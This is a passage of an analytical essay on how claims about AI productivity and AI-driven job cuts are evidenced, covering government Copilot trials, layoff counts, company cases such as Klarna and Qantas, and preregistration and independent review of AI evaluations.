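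The Treasury's evaluators calculated that a mid-level official would need to move only 13 minutes a week to more valuable work to cover the cost of the licence. They did not measure how much time people saved. Forrester's figures give a similar result: at $38 an hour, a $30 monthly licence pays for itself if a user saves 47 minutes a month, or 11 minutes a week. But licences are only a third of Forrester's costs, and it counts only half the time saved. If one includes everything except any effect on sales and staff turnover, users would have to save about 16 minutes every working day to break even.

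A survey of willing users was unlikely to show savings below the bar of 13 minutes a week, so it was unlikely to give a reason not to buy. The more useful questions were whether staff spent the saved time on anything valuable and which staff benefited. The Treasury's evaluators did recommend limiting any future deployment to particular staff and uses. Most participants appear to have kept their licences. Early in 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency said it had no plans for further government-wide trials and left the matter to individual agencies.

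### Forty-three minutes in the NHS

The largest purchase came in June 2026, when NHS England announced Copilot for 505,000 clinicians and support staff (*500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*). The announcement cited a trial with more than 30,000 workers in 90 organisations that found an average saving of 43 minutes a day. Constantin (*NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, 2026) valued the deal at roughly £120 million and noted that Microsoft was struggling with an adoption rate of 3 per cent among its business customers.

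The 43-minute figure was also self-reported, as Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) had made clear the previous autumn. The article also gave a projection that a full roll-out could save up to 400,000 hours a month, equal to five weeks per person a year. Those two figures are consistent only if the roll-out covers about 26,000 people, close to the size of the trial. Shared among 505,000 staff, 400,000 hours is 48 minutes each a month.

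Office Watch reports that the consulting firm Accenture wrote the evaluation and is a major Microsoft partner that sells Copilot installation to the British government. If so, Accenture stood to gain from a favourable result, though a conflict of interest alone does not show that it slanted the evaluation. Office Watch is a critical secondary source, and its headline gives the "real number" as 12 minutes, which is the tax authority's result. Tax officials and hospital staff do different work, so neither 12 nor 43 minutes can be taken as the real number for the NHS.

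The purchase may be sensible even if the trial greatly exaggerated the time saved. The deal comes to about £240 per person. If an hour of staff time costs the NHS £20, an assumed figure, then 12 useful hours from each person over the whole contract would cover the licences. But the exaggeration would matter a great deal to a hospital that cut its administrative staff on the assumption that everyone now had 43 spare minutes a day.

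| Study | Who supplied the data | Comparison group | Main result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, for Microsoft | 16 interviewees, 367 survey respondents | None | 116% return for an imaginary company | Microsoft had a figure to show buyers |
| Government Digital Service | 7,115 of 20,000 licence holders | None | 26 minutes a day | The tax authority, a participant, began a rollout of 32,000 licences |
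| Department for Business and Trade | 300 diaries from 1,000 licence holders | Five people in observed tasks, six interviewed | Small savings on most tasks, no evidence of higher productivity | Licences withdrawn, value for money still under study in September 2025 |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 1,716 users | 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day, apparently per task | All staff had already received the free version in April 2025 |
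| Digital Transformation Agency | Over 2,000 participants | None | About an hour a day on some tasks | No further government-wide trials planned |
| Australian Treasury | 218 staff | None described | 13 minutes a week would cover the licence | Most participants kept their licences |
| NHS trial | Over 30,000 staff had access | Unclear | 43 minutes a day | Copilot for 505,000 staff |

### What the vendor does with a buyer's study

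A study a government runs for its own purposes can become sales material, and it is more persuasive than one the vendor paid for. Microsoft's *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI* advertises a webinar in which the company and the Government Digital Service jointly present the British findings. Microsoft's *AI Data Drop* converts the 26 minutes saved into the equivalent of 1,130 civil servants getting a full year back every year. Reaching that number requires assuming that all 20,000 licence holders saved as much time as the 7,115 who answered the survey. Microsoft then tells business leaders that "AI can deliver measurable ROI, fast", although the trial did not measure return on investment. Its closest measure was the share of users who agreed Copilot was good value, which was 85 per cent.

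Microsoft similarly cited an Australian evaluation of Copilot. *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants* (Puthucode) called the evaluation independent and said it showed "significant productivity gains". The evaluation was independent of Microsoft, but the gains were participants' own estimates, which the Digital Transformation Agency had warned might not reflect Copilot's real effect. iTnews also reported an hour a day as the average time saving, although the agency had tied that figure to three kinds of task.

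### Buyers who cannot run a test

Many public buyers have neither the in-house analysts nor the thousands of licences that the departments in these trials had. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed employees of seven American cities and found that cities often acquire AI outside the usual purchasing process, for instance through a free trial or because a tool costs too little to need a formal competition. Nobody then has an obvious occasion to ask for evidence, and a single city may have little power to insist on it.

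Evolv Technologies sold schools walk-through weapons scanners, which it advertised as using AI to tell weapons from harmless belongings. A sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tested the scanners in 2021. The BBC later reported that they had missed large knives in 42 per cent of 24 walk-throughs, according to a fuller private version of the centre's report. IPVM, a trade publication on security equipment, reported that Evolv had edited the public version before its release. A school that read the public report could not have known what was missing, and few schools are equipped to repeat the test.

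In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv had made false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items in schools. The settlement barred Evolv from making such claims without support and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts, which typically ran for several years. Those schools could again use evidence about the scanners to decide whether to keep them. A buyer with more bargaining power could have asked for the same right at the start, by making the contract depend on a test in its own building.

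## Evidence offered for cutting jobs

A company that lays off staff because it thinks AI can do their work may not get those people back, so one might expect it to test the system first. Outsiders can seldom tell whether it did, because they usually have only the reason the company gave when it announced the cuts.

### What the layoff counts measure

The most quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it counts the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. In November 2026, employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of 75,321 cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That brought the AI total to 142,393 for the year, about a fifth of all announced cuts, and to 214,218 since 2023.

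Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the reasons employers give for job cuts without checking whether they are true, and its wording has sometimes obscured this. Its *Challenger Report* (2025) says AI "was cited for" 6,280 cuts in November 2025 but "is responsible for" 54,694 over the year to date. The second phrase presents AI as the cause, although both numbers come from employers' statements.

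Economists at Goldman Sachs also counted layoffs attributed to AI, and found 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Challenger's total to the end of October was about 193,000. The closeness of the two figures doesn't confirm that AI caused the cuts, because both counts rely on companies' explanations.

Challenger's monthly AI figure also swings too much to measure what AI can do. It was 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can move the total. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies in November and 15,790 in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters. That month Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, naming AI among the reasons. One company's plan for the next few years therefore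 probably explains much of the November jump. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, advises caution with the Challenger report, partly because it does not separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones.

The counts also miss some jobs lost to AI. If a company freezes hiring, or lets a team shrink as people leave, it has no layoffs to announce. Goldman's own model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June 2026, while the layoffs in Goldman's count average about 5,000 a month. The model could be wrong, but unlike the counts, it estimates AI's effect on jobs.

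Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the data do not show AI replacing workers "en masse". *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Goldman's analysts, who wrote in August that AI's effect on hiring was clearly visible, though "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Both can be right, since AI may be taking work from graphic designers and customer service staff without much effect on total employment.

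### Executives' optimism

If companies don't publish a test, their executives' confidence may be the main evidence that AI can do the work. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, described research on how far such confidence can be trusted. Ma and colleagues studied US public companies over the past five years, using millions of employee reviews from Glassdoor, thousands of financial performance reports, and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs.

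Productivity was strongly linked to employees' feelings about AI but had no measurable link to managers' optimism about it. Employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews in general. Announcements of AI investment and of AI-related job cuts became more frequent together. Ma concludes that the layoffs are self-defeating, because they make people fear the technology that is supposed to make them more productive.

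The finding about optimism is a good reason not to accept an executive's confidence in place of a test, although some optimistic managers may turn out to be right about future gains. Ma also cites an Atlanta Federal Reserve study in which about 90 per cent of executives said AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. Some executives who cut jobs because of AI are therefore probably relying on a forecast.

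The argument that layoffs destroy the gains is weaker. A company in trouble may have low productivity, unhappy staff and layoffs at once, whatever it does with AI. The link between investment and job cuts also has more than one explanation. Ma thinks managers cut staff to show a return on their spending, but AI washing would produce the same pattern if the companies that talk most about AI also use it as a convenient explanation for cuts they would have made anyway.

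Ma and colleagues found that share prices barely moved on average when companies announced AI-related layoffs. This doesn't show whether blaming AI helped the companies, which depends on how their shares would have moved if they had blamed falling sales instead. The shares might well have dropped, in which case blaming AI did help.

### Four companies

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, matched human agents on customer satisfaction, and cut the time customers needed to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to less than two.

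The announcement did not explain how Klarna arrived at 700. If every chat had taken 11 minutes of an agent's time, 2.3 million chats would have kept about 2,800 people busy for a month. Agents can handle several chats at once, and many of the chats were probably simple, so 700 may be a reasonable or even cautious estimate. But readers could not check it, and Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had reason to impress investors.

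In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant, however, and later that year raised its estimate of the assistant's work to that of 853 agents. The early satisfaction score and the later complaint about quality are compatible, because an average can hold steady while customers with the hardest problems get worse service, and a single month leaves little time for such problems to surface.

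In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, admitting that it had not adequately considered everything relevant to the decision.

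The bank's figure may still have been correct. If calls would have risen by 3,000 a week without the bot, and the bot took 2,000 of them, staff would still have 1,000 more calls a week than before. The bot would be a success, but the bank would still need everyone who answered the phones. The case for cutting 45 jobs depended on how much work was left for staff, which the 2,000 figure doesn't measure.

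Block, the American company behind the payment service Cash App, made a much larger cut in February 2026, when it announced that more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees would go. Jack Dorsey, who runs the company, argued that smaller teams could do more with AI tools. Block's share price jumped, which makes it one of the exceptions in Ma's account. Investors may have believed Dorsey about the tools, but they may also have thought that Block had too many people, since its workforce had more than tripled between 2019 and 2022. The share price would rise in either case, but a comparison of similar teams with and without the tools, made before the cuts, could help to separate the two explanations.

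In the most recent case, AI is mostly a plan for later. On 10 November 2026, the airline Qantas announced plans to cut about 850 jobs over the coming years under a deal with the consulting firm Accenture. Its chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, called the scale and speed of change "unprecedented" and said that standing still was not an option. *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Accenture's teams in India will take over most back-office functions, which automation and AI will eventually transform further. The first changes, in areas such as finance and marketing, are due by mid-2027.

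Information Age mentions no evaluation of an AI system. Qantas may have run one and kept it private, perhaps because it contains commercial terms, and that would not suggest the result was bad or rigged. The first stage may not have needed one, because people will still do most of the work. For that stage, the useful evidence would be a comparison of cost and quality between the teams in Australia and those in India. When Qantas later considers automating the work, it will have to compare AI with Accenture's staff, who may be much cheaper than the people they replaced. An AI system that would have saved money in Sydney might save little by then.

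The Australian Services Union accused Qantas of using AI as an excuse to move jobs to India, according to The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026). The union also said Qantas had told it earlier in the year that there was no plan to send jobs offshore. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but Qantas's own description of the deal supports part of the complaint, since the move to India comes first and the automation later. However, Qantas disclosed the move in the same announcement, which gives readers enough information to avoid counting all 850 jobs as lost to AI.

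### Cutting jobs before AI can do the work

A company can have good reasons to plan cuts that no current test would justify, because AI abilities have risen quickly. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers down, but a year later METR thought newer tools probably made them materially faster. A company that planned its 2030 workforce around a test of today's systems would probably keep too many people in some jobs and train new staff for work that was about to disappear.

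Procter & Gamble cannot test the AI systems it will use in 2030, so any planned cuts that depend on them rest on a forecast. The company can support that forecast by showing how fast AI has been improving at the company's own tasks. It can also make the cuts in stages and decide beforehand what result would stop the next stage. A company that makes all the cuts at the start loses this chance to learn, and saves money sooner only if the forecast is right.

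The timing of layoffs can also make AI's role hard to see. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A company might introduce a system in a good year, keep its staff, and dismiss them two years later when sales fall. If it blamed either the system or the fall in sales, it would be partly right, but Challenger's table of reasons would not show that the system made the cut possible and the fall in sales triggered it.

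Other companies cut jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that produces the count, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the individual jobs. Ma and colleagues found that some companies laid people off before they invested, to free up capital. A company that cuts its marketing team to spend the money on computing doesn't have to show that AI can do the marketing, and it is AI washing only if it suggests that AI can.

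The evidence to ask for therefore depends on the claim:

| What the company says | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI already does this work | Output, quality and total staff hours, with and without AI |
| AI will soon do this work | Progress so far on the company's own tasks, and a result that would halt later cuts |
| The company needs the money for AI | The expected return on the investment, compared with keeping the staff |
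| Cheaper staff will do the work now, and AI later | Cost and quality of the new teams, then a test of AI against them |

Showing that AI saves each person some time is not enough to support the first claim. The British government's Copilot trial reported a saving of 26 minutes a day, and at that rate it takes about 17 people to free one full working day. AI cannot do the job of any of those 17 people. The company can employ one person fewer only if it can reorganise the work so that the other 16 absorb what that person did, and surveys of time saved do not test whether it can.

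### Requiring evidence before the cuts

Magrini advises employers to start with a specific problem, choose measures of success, and then test AI against the status quo. Many companies would benefit from following this advice, and a government could go further and require it. An employer that wanted to dismiss staff because of AI would first have to publish measured effects, and the staff would help choose the measures and check the results.

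The main objection to validating claims that AI can replace staff is the expense. Suppose a company thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that an AI system can replace 20 of its staff. In the first year, the cut would save £800,000 if the company is right, and cost £1.2 million in lost customers and rehiring if it is wrong. Cutting now has an expected gain of £200,000 (0.7 × 800,000 − 0.3 × 1,200,000). A three-month trial would delay the cut, reducing the possible saving to £600,000. If the trial always gave the right answer, the company would avoid the loss, and its expected gain before paying for the trial would be £420,000 (0.7 × 600,000). The trial would therefore be worth running if it cost less than £220,000.

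A company that was 95 per cent sure would expect to gain £700,000 by cutting now and only £570,000 by waiting. With these figures, the trial stops being worthwhile once the company is more than about 86 per cent sure, even if the trial is free. A rule that applied to every employer would therefore delay some that already had good evidence.

But the calculation includes only the employer's gains and losses. If the company is wrong, 20 people lose their jobs needlessly, and they and whoever pays their unemployment benefits bear most of the loss. An employer that ignores these losses will run too few trials, which is the best argument for requiring evidence. The argument is stronger for a large cut that would be hard to reverse than for leaving a few vacancies unfilled.

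Real trials are also less reliable than the one in the example. Even METR, which specialises in measuring AI, did not trust the speed-up it found in its second trial. If a law required a precise figure from every employer, most of the figures would be unreliable. It would be cheaper to require employers to disclose what they had measured, over what period and compared with what, and to say so if they had measured nothing. Many already hold useful records, such as call volumes, overtime and error rates.

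If employers had to produce evidence only when they named AI as the reason for job cuts, they could avoid the duty by citing "restructuring", which is already one of the most common reasons in Challenger's reports. The rule would then discourage AI washing without giving workers better evidence about their jobs. It would be harder to avoid if it covered every large cut in a department that had recently adopted AI, but some employers would then have to produce evidence about a system that had nothing to do with their decision.

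Workers can see things that a dashboard doesn't show. At Commonwealth Bank, they knew about the overtime and the team leaders on the phones. But workers have reason to want a system that might replace them to do badly, and could take longer than necessary to check its answers. Andy Challenger calls short surveys of employees the "gold standard" for learning how AI affects their engagement, but a survey that asked staff whether AI could replace them would be a poor test of the system.

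Staff and managers could instead agree on the measures before the trial, draw the cases at random, and share the records. They would also have to agree on what result would justify the cut. If the bank and the union had agreed beforehand how far the number of calls reaching staff had to fall to justify cutting 45 jobs, the phone records could have resolved their dispute before anyone received a redundancy notice.

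## Preregistering an AI evaluation

An agreement about what result would justify a job cut is more useful if neither side can quietly change it later. Preregistration makes changes visible because the evaluator files a time-stamped plan before anyone sees the results. Researchers often use a public registry such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, where they can keep the plan hidden until they publish.

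Many of the choices that changed the support desk's result can still be made after the data come in. A manager who dislikes the score can leave out the hard tickets, count tickets instead of staff time, or lower the pass mark from 75 per cent to 70. If the company has filed a plan, anyone who compares it with the report can see the change. A plan can also make accidental findings less likely. Suppose an AI system has no effect, and the company measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a benefit by accident. The chance that at least one will show a benefit is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95^10). If the company has to name one outcome beforehand, the chance is 5 per cent.

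Preregistration also benefits honest evaluators. The Department for Work and Pensions fixed its analysis in advance, so nobody can accuse it of picking the higher of its two Copilot estimates after seeing the results.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure for judging the treatment. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8 per cent) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry, before publication.

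Registration required researchers to name their primary outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers could have reported those results as their main finding, 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56 per cent) could have claimed a success, which is close to the rate before registration. The exact number depends on how many of the trials that succeeded on their primary outcome are also among the 12.

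Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Routine heart care improved, which left new treatments with less to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers initiated most of the earlier ones. Tougher comparators are a less likely explanation, because 60 per cent of the earlier trials and 64 per cent of the later ones used a placebo.

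Twelve of the 25 later trials first received funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. These trials registered after they started but before they published results. Registration may have stopped the researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it cannot have influenced their original designs.

Companies gave money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and 21 of those found no significant effect. The sample is small, but it suggests that company support need not produce a favourable result when a public body oversees the trial and the researchers declare in advance which outcome they will measure.

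### Outcome switching

Registration has not stopped outcome switching, in which researchers change a trial's outcomes without telling readers. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each report with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed a correction. The reports correctly presented 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

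Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct if the report declared it, so these figures cover only undisclosed changes. They sent the journals 58 letters of correction, and the journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter, although both were listed as endorsing the reporting rules that the trials had broken.

Other audits looked only at primary outcomes and found lower rates. Across 27 earlier studies, the median share of trials with a discrepancy was 31 per cent. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology (27 per cent). The most common was a change in when researchers measured the outcome. The same change could easily make an AI trial's results look better if problems take weeks to appear. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled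 oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* found switching in 18 per cent of registered cancer trials. Switching was less common in trials with for-profit funding, so evaluators without a commercial sponsor need checking too.

Without registration, the auditors could not have found most of these changes. But someone still had to check each trial, which took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours. Checking a trial takes much less work than running one, but the journals had not done it.

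### PREP-Eval, stage by stage

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval* (2026), adapt preregistration to AI. Their protocol has six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The evaluator records the purpose of the project, what it will measure and what would count as success. Many evaluations start with what to measure and never clearly state why, which can bias everything that follows. An employer could use this phase to disclose that it has already promised its board savings.
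2. **Evaluation design.** The evaluator compares the available methods, justifies a choice and specifies the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** The evaluator sets a timetable, asks for comments and finalises the plan. In step 3.2, the evaluator files everything so far in a time-stamped repository.
4. **Data collection.** The evaluator runs pilot tests, fixes any problems, documents the changes and then collects the full data.
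5. **Data analysis.** After a first look at the data, the evaluator can adjust the analysis plan. The planned analyses follow, along with checks on their assumptions.
6. **Conclusions and review.** In step 6.4, the evaluator explains every deviation from the plan and files the final report with the original registration.

The adjustment in phase 5 needs the most scrutiny because by then the evaluator has seen the data and may know which analysis gives the more favorable result. Readers can compare the two filings and should treat any analysis that appears only in the second as exploratory.

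The registration can be public or private. A private one, perhaps shared with a review board, protects trade secrets and dangerous details, but few people can check it. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages evaluators from running a study first and registering it afterwards. Reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, which an evaluator who has already finished the study cannot make.

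Carro and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on five existing studies, which they fitted to it afterwards, and one hypothetical example. The examples show that the protocol can describe many kinds of evaluation, but not that using it makes an evaluation more honest. The protocol may be most useful to a buyer who writes it into the evaluator's contract, a use its designers suggest.

### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

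Anyone can run a released AI model in secret, find settings that produce the result they want, and then register those settings as the plan. Drug researchers can't do this, because they have to treat the patients before they can see a trial's results.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to prevent p-hacking by researchers who use language models to label data. The researcher chooses the prompts, settings and analysis using current models, then registers them along with a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher then runs the analysis on the first qualifying model to come out. Evaluators who use AI models as graders have the same problem.

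Thomas and colleagues set two tasks in which any effect they found would be false. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged whether the person had eaten fewer calories on the second day, which is true about half the time. They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A configuration counted as producing a false effect if the model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower in calories in at least 53 per cent of the pairs.

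On the next model, 17 of 23 false effects disappeared in the review task (74 per cent) and 32 of 44 in the diary task (73 per cent). The researchers also preregistered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok. When the researchers simulated someone who deliberately registered the most promising configuration, at least 60 per cent of false effects still disappeared.

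Of the 184 usable runs in the diary, 44 (24 per cent) reached the 53 per cent mark. A configuration that had reached it on one model reached it on the next model 27 per cent of the time, so searching for a good configuration beforehand gave a researcher almost no advantage. Without the protocol, a researcher who tried every configuration could have got the false result on 15 of the 18 models that gave usable answers.

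A 27 per cent chance of a false effect is still high, mainly because the threshold was low. With 100 diary pairs, luck alone typically shifts the result by several points. At the conventional level of statistical significance, which here requires 59 per cent, only two of the 184 runs would have counted. A real study should use more cases and a stricter threshold. When the researchers built a real effect into the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as a second run on the same model did.

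The evidence covers only two yes-or-no tasks. An employer deciding whether to buy a particular product can't test a different one instead, but it can get similar protection by testing the product on tickets that customers have not yet written.

### A preregistration for the support desk

Suppose the company with the support desk plans to cut the desk's staff time by a third, from 300 hours a month to 200, because it expects AI to do the rest. It could file the following plan in January:

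| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to cut 100 staff hours a month. Managers favour the cut and have told the board to expect it. They have not signed with the vendor or given anyone notice. |
| Earlier tests | One pilot on 50 old tickets, using four versions of the AI's instructions. The best version resolved 41. |
| Tickets | Every ticket that arrives in February and March, about 2,000. A random draw sends half to the AI first and half straight to staff. |
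| System | The version and price plan the company would buy, with access to the help pages and customer records. Staff practise with it for two weeks beforehand. |
| Main measure | Staff minutes per ticket, including time spent checking the AI's answers and handling tickets that customers reopen within 30 days. |
| Quality measure | Share of tickets that customers reopen within 30 days. |
| Analysis | Compare the averages of the two halves. Label every other comparison as exploratory. |
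| Go ahead if | The AI saves at least 40 per cent of staff time, and the share of reopened tickets rises by no more than 3 percentage points. |
| Stop if | Either condition fails. The company then makes no AI-related cuts on the desk for a year, but may keep the AI to help staff. |
| Publication | Staff receive the results and the ticket records by 31 May, whatever the outcome. |

The pass mark is higher than the planned cut to leave a margin for busy weeks and bad luck. In the earlier example, the AI saved 46 per cent of staff time once staff had learned to check its answers quickly. A system that saved that much would reach the 40 per cent pass mark in about 19 trials out of 20. One that saved only a third would reach it in about 1 trial out of 40, so a pass would be strong evidence that the system saves more than a third. These odds assume that all tickets of the same kind take equally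 long. Real tickets vary more, so the company might need a longer trial to be as sure.

The first two rows matter most to a sceptical reader because they disclose what the managers hope to find and what they already know. The row on stopping shows whether the evaluation can affect the decision, and a company that cannot fill it in has probably already decided.

### How many evaluators preregister

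Few AI evaluators seem to preregister, although the data on this are poor. None of the 635 benchmark records that Reuel and colleagues compiled links to a preregistration. But they filled in the records mostly from existing databases and leave pre-test plans to separate registries, so a missing link doesn't prove that an evaluation wasn't preregistered.

At least one recent benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), was preregistered. It tests what language models leave out of clinical answers. The researchers filed a plan on OSF before the main data collection and also published a table of their deviations from it, some of them large. They had planned to apply a structured scoring method to every response in the main phase and to exclude pilot data, but they scored only 245 of 3,600 main-run responses this way and used 540 scores from a pilot. They also skipped a planned check of the method against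 physicians' judgements. Readers have good reason to give those scores less weight, and they know this only because the researchers registered a plan and reported their deviations.

Official guidance does not yet require anyone to follow this example. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, has since built on the draft in a guide for third-party evaluators. Kelly and colleagues suggest that preregistration could become mandatory for randomised trials of AI as the field matures. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute already uses preregistration.

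Common standards for evaluation also have support outside government. In June 2026 a group called Evals-Consensus published guidance based on a public consultation and a Delphi survey, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions to identify agreement. According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, and individuals and organisations worldwide signed an accompanying statement. Better reporting would make it easier to check a study against its plan, but only if the evaluator had filed one.

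### What a registration cannot stop

An evaluator can preregister a slanted question and answer it honestly. The vendor of the support-desk AI could register a test on routine tickets only, set the pass mark at 85 per cent and report a score of 90. It would have followed its plan, but readers would learn little about savings on the whole desk. The time stamp might make the test look more rigorous than it is. Readers still have to judge the tasks, the comparator and the metric.

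A preregistration's time stamp doesn't show what researchers did beforehand. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template for researchers to report how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. A researcher who tried 15 prompts may have been developing the experiment properly, but may also have kept the one that gave the expected answer. The template relies on the researcher to admit this. Using new test cases provides more protection, because a prompt that did well by luck on the old cases has no such advantage on new ones.

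A company could also register several plans privately and publish only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes registrations public after a set period. Both measures help only if the company uses those registries and somebody searches them. A contract or union agreement could require a single registration and name the person who will compare it with the final report.

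Finally, a company can fail its own test and still go ahead with its plan. A registry can't block staffing decisions, and if the decision rule was filed privately, ignoring it may not even embarrass anyone. If the employees have a copy, managers will at least have to explain what changed their minds. They might have a good reason, such as a sudden fall in customers, but they could no longer cite the trial as support.

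*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper about tests that try to make models misbehave, recommends preregistering the criteria for a decision before anyone makes it. But it warns that no change in method can resolve a conflict of interest, which requires independent evaluators.

### Models that change during the test

AI developers update their models so often that a fixed evaluation plan can seem impractical. If a vendor replaced a support desk's model halfway through the evaluation, an employer that insisted on the preregistered version would be testing a product it could no longer buy.

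The plan can allow for model updates by stating a rule instead of naming a model. The company could commit to continuing the trial after an update and reporting the results from before and after it separately. Thomas and colleagues recommend criteria precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new model qualifies, such as price and a minimum benchmark score. Releases are also frequent enough that waiting for a new model adds little delay. During the ten months they studied, a researcher starting on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for the next qualifying model.

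Preregistration allows unforeseen changes. Carro and colleagues let evaluators return to earlier phases, revise the plan and keep a dated record of each version. If the company files a change before seeing the affected results, the new plan is nearly as trustworthy as the old one. Changing the metric after seeing the results deserves much more suspicion, even if the company discloses the change.

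The objection is stronger for exploratory work. People who probe a model for unexpected failures cannot list them beforehand, and a strict plan could stop them from following a promising lead. They can explore first, label what they find as exploratory, and then register a second test to measure how often the failure occurs. An employer deciding whether to cut jobs is in a simpler position, because its pass mark depends on how many hours of work the desk must cover, and a new model does not change that.

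## Adversarial review and who pays the evaluator

A company can preregister a slanted test and follow its plan exactly. Someone who wants the opposite result is more likely to object to the slant than the managers who wrote the plan are. An evaluator whose income does not depend on those managers is also freer to report a bad result.

### Choosing a critic

If the support desk's managers choose their own critic, they will probably choose somebody agreeable. Requiring a critic from outside the project does not solve this. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines third-party work as work by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, that includes a colleague from another department or a consultant who hopes for more business.

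Kim and colleagues also intend their process to be constructive. Reviewers interview everyone from leaders to the people the system affects, and recommend improvements. The researchers tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large firm and a housing tool at a public agency, and found problems specific to each. A company that wants to improve its system may learn more from this than from a hostile review. But a board deciding whether to believe its managers also needs to hear from a critic who would be pleased to prove them wrong. One way to find such a critic is to let the staff who might lose their jobs choose one, while the company pays a fee fixed in advance.

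The critic needs the ticket records as well as the report. A critic who saw only the vendor's 90 per cent figure for routine tickets might suspect it was misleading, but could not work out how much staff time the AI saved across the whole desk. Access to the AI also helps, because the critic can test it on tickets the vendor did not choose. To protect customers' privacy, the critic may have to work in the company's offices or with names removed. These precautions slow the work, but they are seldom a good reason to refuse access altogether.

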